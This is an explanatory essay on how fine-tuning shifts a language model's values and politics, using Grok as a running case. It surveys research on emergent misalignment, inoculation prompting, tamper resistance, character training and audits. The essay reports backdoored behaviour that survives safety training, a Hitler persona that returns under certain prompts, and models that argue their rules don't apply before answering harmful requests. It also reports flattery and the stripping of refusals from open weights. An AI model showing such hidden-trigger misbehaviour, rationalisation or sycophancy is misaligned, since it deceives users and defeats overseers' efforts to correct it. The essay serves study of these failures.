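A developer can lose a model's old values because they are fragile. The new values often differ from what the developer intended because training tends to produce broad changes, even when the developer wants a narrow one. For example, a developer might want a model to lean right on taxes without changing its position on abortion.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models learn general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. Soligo and colleagues compared the two by efficiency and stability. A solution is usually called efficient if it fits the training answers with a small change to the weights, and stable if it still fits them when the weights are slightly disturbed.

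An invented example shows why the broad solution can be the more efficient. Suppose training has to move a model's answers about taxes 2 points to the right, and it can adjust two numbers. One, g, affects every subject, and the other, t, affects only taxes. Any combination in which g + t = 2 fits the training answers perfectly:

| Solution | g | t | Size of change (g² + t²) | Shift on taxes | Shift on abortion |
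|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The shared solution needs half as large a change. Ordinary training would also reach it if both numbers started at zero, because every example about taxes changes g and t equally. The model would then move a point to the right on abortion without seeing any examples about it.

To get the narrow solution, the developer has to supply examples about abortion with the old answers, which would hold g at zero. Examples about programming would do little, since they don't show the model what to keep saying about politics. This may partly explain why Graham and colleagues' left-trained model kept about half its shift after they added 200 neutral answers. On the persona account, the assistant's character plays the role of g in a real network, which has no single parameter for every subject.

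Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training the open model Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps changed during each run. If a narrow solution were easy to reach, some runs should have learned the advice equally well while behaving better elsewhere. The apparent differences between runs shrank as the researchers used more test questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model had learned its narrow material, the more broadly misaligned it became.

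Narrow solutions may still be reachable, because the search covered only one model and one dataset, and changing the step size is a weak way to look for them. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also questions how robust the broad change is, because seemingly minor properties of the training data could alter it considerably. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. A developer who knows that a slant will spread may therefore still be unable to predict which behaviours it will affect.

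Instructions can also be imprecise. The instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims did not specify which claims or how far to go, so Grok had to fill in the rest from associations already in its weights. About a third of Grok's answers moved left after the July 2025 edits, and the *New York Times* saw its answers on social topics as a sign that system prompts gave Musk limited control, as The Decoder notes.

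### Where does the leftward default come from?

Graham and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 that found language models typically lean left, and most of the models in the *Washington Post*'s 2026 test did too. An attempt to move a model to the right therefore probably starts from a left-leaning position. People have proposed several causes for this lean, all with more confidence than the evidence supports.

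Musk blames the training text. VentureBeat reports that in June 2025 he complained of "far too much garbage" in other AI models, and Meta has made a milder version of the same complaint. The idea is reasonable, since a model learns its first associations from that text. Rozado's inconclusive results from base models are weak evidence against it, and the evidence for it is not much stronger.

Pretraining text alone also cannot easily explain the differences between chatbots. In the *Post*'s test, GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-leaning answers far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. OpenAI and Google presumably pretrain on much of the same internet text, so something later, most likely post-training, must determine how much of any lean users see. Gemini might still have a left lean that users don't see because it tends to give both sides.

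Raters are another possible cause of a model's political lean, since reward training can turn a slight preference among them into a strong one in the model. But the arithmetic of reward training shows only that this is possible. A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, once with left-leaning raters and once with right-leaning raters, and compare the results.

xAI's guidance to its tutors came closest to half of that test, and it had little visible effect on Grok. DeepSeek V4 Pro is another awkward case. It leaned clearly left on the *Post*'s American political questions, and a Chinese company has no obvious reason to hire raters who think like American Democrats. Its lean could come from English-language text or from the output of American models.

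The remaining candidate is that output. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that on 30 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that xAI had to some extent "distilled" OpenAI's models. Distillation means using one model's output to train another. TechRound, drawing on the *New York Times* and Reuters, reports that Musk first replied, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", and said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own. He later told the court that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". Validation is narrower, because a company can check its model against a rival's without training on the rival's answers.

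Musk had no reason to invent this testimony while suing OpenAI, so it is strong evidence that some distillation happened. But it is weak evidence about Grok's politics, because the testimony as reported does not establish how much of OpenAI's output xAI used, for which versions of Grok, or whether any of it concerned politics. Grok resembles ChatGPT when its editorial instructions are removed, but shared internet text could explain this as well as distillation could. Even if distillation passed a political lean to Grok, it would not explain why OpenAI's models had that lean.

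The causes may also work together. Pretraining text could give a model a mild lean, raters could strengthen it, and developers who train on the output of one another's models could then spread it. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, so a company trying to correct the lean doesn't know which one to address.

### Choosing a character or building values?

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects the assistant from characters that the model learned in pretraining. This would explain why trained values are easy to overturn and hard to set precisely. Ten examples could hardly teach a model a new set of values, but they might be enough to make it switch to a different character. Pretraining text contains many conservatives, but few who hold exactly the views on 41 political questions that xAI's owner might want, so a developer who tries to instill a few of those views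 is likely to also get the other views of whichever character the model adopts.

The rival reading is that post-training builds new values, but only weakly. This reading can also explain the ten examples, because damaging something is easier than making it. How quickly safety training disappears therefore doesn't favour either account.

The speed of recovery should be more informative. A model that can switch back to a familiar character should need few examples, and Wang and colleagues needed only about 120. But *An Emergent Mirage* also found that misaligned models recovered almost at once, and traced most of the effect to the lengths of the answers in their training data. Evening out the lengths while keeping the content largely removed the instant recovery, and further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. Length may also have helped in Wang and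 colleagues' experiment.

Recovery can also be incomplete. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a retrained model described a photograph as an unrelated skydiving scene. After further training on harmless material, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped description instead, and its misalignment score fell from 95 to 55. This is only one example, but it suggests that the further training did not fully restore the model's original behavior.

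Behaviour that is too specific to come from a ready-made character is evidence that training built it. Chinese models refuse far more requests for help with political activity in China than matching requests set abroad, and DeepSeek and its competitors probably had to train much of that distinction. But a cautious Chinese official is also a character that appears in plenty of text, so training may instead have brought out that existing character.

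Selection seems to better explain why a few examples have such broad effects, but building may be needed to explain the results of very long, detailed training. The two are compatible, since a developer could select a character and then alter it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the persona account describes the change at a high level without explaining the mechanism. According to Domingues and colleagues, researchers have tested each competing explanation of emergent misalignment on different data and models, so the results cannot yet show which is right.

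### Is it only role-play?

Much of the evidence that retraining changes a model's values consists of answers to questions about values. A sceptic can object that the model has only learned to play a part, as an actor can give fascist answers on stage without becoming a fascist.

Some results fit this objection well. Paschalides and colleagues' progressive-left models made less left-wing choices on bills than their questionnaire answers suggested, and one of Terry's models disowned a rating it had given. Neither result suggests a settled outlook. The "toxic persona" feature in Wang and colleagues' misaligned models is also what one would expect if a model had taken on a role.

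One reply is that the role has become the model's ordinary behaviour. Bernardelle and colleagues told their models which character to play, and the models stopped when the instruction was removed. A fine-tuned model needs no such instruction and shows the same slant to users who never asked for it and on subjects its training never covered. Calling it a role makes no practical difference to those users.

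Some evidence doesn't rely on asking a model for its views. Many of Feng and colleagues' models revealed a hidden favourite animal in their stories but not in direct answers. Sceptics worry that questionnaires show changes that aren't there, but here a questionnaire would have missed the change. A sceptic can answer that the stories are also part of a performance, but then hardly any behaviour could count against the objection.

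The "only role-play" objection assumes that the model has real values behind the role it plays. If Marks and colleagues are right, the polite assistant is also a role, and retraining replaces one role with another. The values the developer originally trained into the model would then be "only role-play" too. The useful question is then how stable a role is, which researchers can measure by changing the wording, the subject and the task.

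Grok 4 did badly by that standard in July 2025, when its answer on Israel depended on whose opinions it happened to look up. xAI said that the model searched for Musk's views to align itself with the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). The newsletter writer Max Read suggests in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that imitation of Musk also contributed to the Hitler posts, along with a badly worded prompt and new training data. That is speculation, and xAI's account of the posts does not mention imitation of Musk. But the searches do suggest that the model had learned whose product it was but not what positions to take on Israel, abortion or immigration.

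## Can a model's values be made to survive further training?

A safeguard that preserves a model's values when one party trains it further may do nothing when another does. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its human resources advice may shift the model's politics by accident, and would welcome help preventing this. A hobbyist who downloads open weights may remove the model's refusals on purpose, and will try to work around any obstacle. The developer controls the training itself and can change its own model whenever it likes, as xAI and OpenAI have both done.

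### Asking for the trait nobody wants

The best-known way to prevent accidental changes to a model's values during fine-tuning is inoculation prompting, which two groups developed independently and published under that name in October 2025. Before fine-tuning, the company adds an instruction to every training example, asking the model to show the trait it doesn't want the model to learn. It removes the instruction after training.

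Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example, the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

This probably follows from the loss formula for example answers, under which training pushes the model towards each token in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. Suppose the model would open an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The instruction then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. The model still learns to write in capitals because the instruction doesn't make them more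 likely.

The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code. The trained models still wrote insecure code but rarely gave harmful answers on other subjects. The same sentence worked on a dataset of eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, after training on that data had also made GPT-4.1 misaligned. For the insecure code, a more specific instruction describing a model whose code often contains a subtle error also worked. A similar instruction that didn't mention the error failed, so the meaning of the added text matters. On the persona account, the instruction already explains the bad code, so the model can learn to write it without becoming a malicious assistant.

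In their own *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) got similar results in four other settings. In one, they trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem and the assistant praised it. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training examples reduced this tendency, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

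The most practical evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's production reward training, and the company has started using the method to train Claude.

But a company has to know which trait to inoculate against, and one training a model on ordinary workplace advice would probably not suspect a political slant. Graham and colleagues' method of previewing by prompt could also miss the slant. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that inoculation weakens as training continues. Two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

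### The trait can come back

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious drawback. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When a question used the same unusual formatting as those 90 examples, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the behaviour in nine of ten runs when the test had no system prompt. When they put the instruction back, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly every time.

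Other prompts also made the models adopt the Hitler persona again, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between runs. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original. Inoculation seems to have taught the models to misbehave in response to certain prompts, and the researchers could not easily predict which ones.

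Diluting bad examples with ordinary ones can hide a problem in the same way. When insecure code made up 20% of the training file, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions. But when a system prompt asked it to answer in the form of code, 22.3% of its answers were harmful.

The trait returned less often when a model trained on answers it had written itself, or on answers that included reasoning. Anthropic's training has both features, which may explain its better results. To keep the trait from returning, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes restoring the inoculation prompt after training and teaching the model to answer as it does without the prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried an invented marker in the inoculation prompts, but prompts containing the marker still triggered misaligned answers, and prompts that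 negated it often did too.

The company with the human resources file might inoculate its model with a line describing the assistant as a progressive consultant. The finished product's system prompt would probably also call the assistant a consultant, and that resemblance might be enough to bring the slant back. None of these studies tested inoculation on a political slant, so the size of this risk is unknown.

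### Making open weights hard to retrain

Inoculation can't stop someone who wants the model to have the trait, because that person will leave the instruction out. For open models, researchers have tried to make the weights themselves resist retraining. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model as an outsider might, measures how much of the unwanted behaviour returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack restores less of it.

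*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied a method of this kind to knowledge useful for making weapons and to refusals of harmful requests. The paper claims its method was the first to remain robust, but only under the tests its developers considered. This limit matters because an outsider can study a defence and then choose an attack its developers never tested.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences but tested them against different attacks and scored them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation and tries to fix it by testing 21 open models, some with defences, against nine attacks in one framework. There is little reason to rely on a defence until it has passed tests that its developers didn't design.

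Protecting a model's politics this way would be even harder. Developers can simulate attacks that restore weapons knowledge during training because they know what the attackers want to achieve. But 50 ordinary answers about office policy can shift a model's opinions, so weights that resisted every such shift might also resist much legitimate fine-tuning.

### Starting with the pretraining text

"Uncensored" models are easy to make partly because training a model to refuse leaves the forbidden knowledge in its weights. A developer can instead remove that knowledge from the pretraining text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open models. An outsider would then have to teach the model the missing subject, which should take much more work than removing its refusals.

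Filtering training data suits technical knowledge, which a developer can identify and leave out, but not opinions. A model has to learn what conservatives and progressives think to summarise a dispute fairly, and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can then make it argue for either side.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they tested this by adding different amounts of synthetic text about AI to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned. Post-training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

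This experiment concerned conduct, not political opinions. It shows only that the effect survived ordinary post-training, which is a much easier test than an outsider's attempt to reverse it.

Some research gives reason to expect values from pretraining to last. Ji and colleagues argue that further training barely changes what a model learned in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets a model's persona and that later training mostly adjusts how strongly each trait shows. But Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, cite two discouraging results about a related method, which adds documents about good behaviour between pretraining and post-training. Korbak and colleagues found that some of the method's effects faded when the model was trained further for other skills. Baines and colleagues found that a small share of conflicting examples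 in later fine-tuning erased the effects.

### Training in a written character

A developer might also hope that a complete character will last longer than a set of separate habits. Companies such as Anthropic already train their models this way but keep the details private. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version, which has three stages:

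1. The researchers write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A second model answers questions with these statements in its prompt, while the model in training answers the same questions without them. Direct preference optimisation then teaches the model in training to prefer the first set of answers.
3. The partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Training on these texts adds details that the original statements left out.

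Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into three small open models. They then tried to break each character by adding requests to 500 ordinary questions, such as asking the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. They used a classifier to predict from each answer which character the model had been trained to have.

Characters defined only in a system prompt often turned into a generic helpful assistant. Adjusting the models' internal activity worked well on two models and badly on the third. The trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average.

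In another test, the original model answered a question and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". On a scale where 1 means perfect recognition, models trained only through the second stage scored 0.66 to 0.84, while those that completed the third scored 0.86 to 0.95.

A trained character therefore holds up better than a system prompt when a user pushes against it. Grok 3's instruction about Musk and Trump, which a user briefly got around, may have had the same weakness as the system prompts in these tests. But most of the 11 characters differ more in manner than in values, and all three models had fewer than 10 billion weights. The main tests also challenged the characters through conversation, not further training. The method can also train in a malicious character, so an outsider could use it to replace the developer's chosen character.

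### When later training rewards the opposite

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a trained character survives further training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on constitutions with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six cheeses common in America, and favour America. They included the cheese rule because the original model had no such preference, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked. It had worked, and the trained models almost always chose an American company over a foreign one.

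The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. In 60 training steps, the share of these requests to which the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers rose from 8% to 82%. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other requests, the share of harmful answers was still 65% after 120 steps.

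Even the delay had little to do with the rule against harm, because a model trained without that rule resisted about as well. The character training changed how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Giving the character-trained models their constitution again did not restore their refusals.

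The preference for America also often faded, although none of the new rewards concerned it. This discouraging result is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether a political opinion lasts. Some effects of the earlier training did survive. The models lied barely more after the maths training than before it. After a separate round of training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, they still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on tasks that didn't involve code.

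Researchers at OpenAI report a better result in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They replaced 5% of the data in a round of reward training with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They later fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its behaviour on alignment tests worsened less than that of a comparison model given the same amount of ordinary training. They say more work is needed to find out which part of the training was responsible.

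The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how much bad medical training damaged the model's behaviour elsewhere, while Khursheed and colleagues mainly tested whether a model would learn the rewarded behaviour. Training in good values seems to limit the side effects of later training without stopping a model from learning what that training directly teaches. If so, it could help the company with the human resources file but would do very little to stop a hobbyist.

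### When the developer makes the change

No training method can stop a developer from changing a model's values later, because the developer can always train the model again. The available remedies instead help outsiders find out what the developer has done.

Publishing system prompts is the easiest of these, and it has proved useful. The *New York Times* could replay Grok's old prompts because they were available. But xAI's published record was incomplete even before the company stopped updating it.

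Even a complete record of prompts would leave out the weights, and the same prompt can have very different effects on different weights. Dubiński and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. One test prompt combined two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. With that prompt, the retrained models gave misaligned answers at especially high rates, while the original GPT-4.1 did not become misaligned. This supports Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism, but it doesn't show that xAI's training had left a similar weakness in Grok.

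A change log could cover the weights too, listing and dating each new training round, filter and search source. With an honest log, xAI could have explained in a line or two why Grok's answer about western civilisation changed overnight. But developers don't always understand the effects of their changes. If OpenAI had announced in April 2025 that it was adding a reward based on users' ratings, few readers would have predicted the flattery that followed. A developer could also leave out a change it wanted to hide.

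Version pinning lets a business keep using a dated version of a model after the developer releases a newer one. Graham and colleagues pinned the GPT-4.1 version of 14 April 2025, but they point out that their results still depend on how long OpenAI keeps it available and on an API that outsiders can't inspect. Customers also have to trust the provider to serve the version they asked for, and Gao and colleagues found that some services offering Llama models didn't.

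Pinning a model version preserves its faults as well as its virtues. Anyone who had pinned the flattering version of GPT-4o would have kept the flattery after OpenAI withdrew that version. Pinning also doesn't help people who read Grok's replies on X, since they can't choose which version answers them. Downloading open weights is the most secure form of pinning, because the developer can't alter that copy.

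An outside auditor with access to the weights, the training data and the guidance given to raters could investigate whether xAI's tutors had shifted Grok's politics, which nobody outside the company can do now. But the findings would apply only to the version the auditor examined, and the developer could retrain the model at any time.

Standard tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in response to certain cues. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, safety training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks. An auditor who doesn't know what was in the training data is unlikely to guess the right cues.

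Audits and pinning would work better together. The auditor could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. Somebody with access to the developer's servers could later use it to check that the company was still running the audited version. A published prompt and a change log would show most of the changes the fingerprint can't detect, such as new instructions and search sources.

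### Values that resist correction

If a developer could make a model's values permanent, it would have to get them right the first time. When users caught Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions, xAI promised to fix the model itself. That fix would have been impossible if Grok's weights had resisted all further training, because the same kind of training can correct a fault or introduce one.

Some bad behaviour can already survive further training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they encountered a trigger. The behaviour could persist through further fine-tuning, reward training and training designed to expose it.

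Jagadeesh and colleagues want a model to resist harmful changes and still accept good ones. Their model was harder to steer towards harm with prompts, but they could still steer it towards beneficial behaviour. Among other traits, they rewarded corrigibility, or openness to correction by people, and found that recent models are still relatively weak at it.

This approach depends on agreement about which changes are harmful. People can agree easily enough about dangerous medical advice, but agreement is much harder in politics, where xAI could call a shift to the right a correction and its critics could call the same shift damage.
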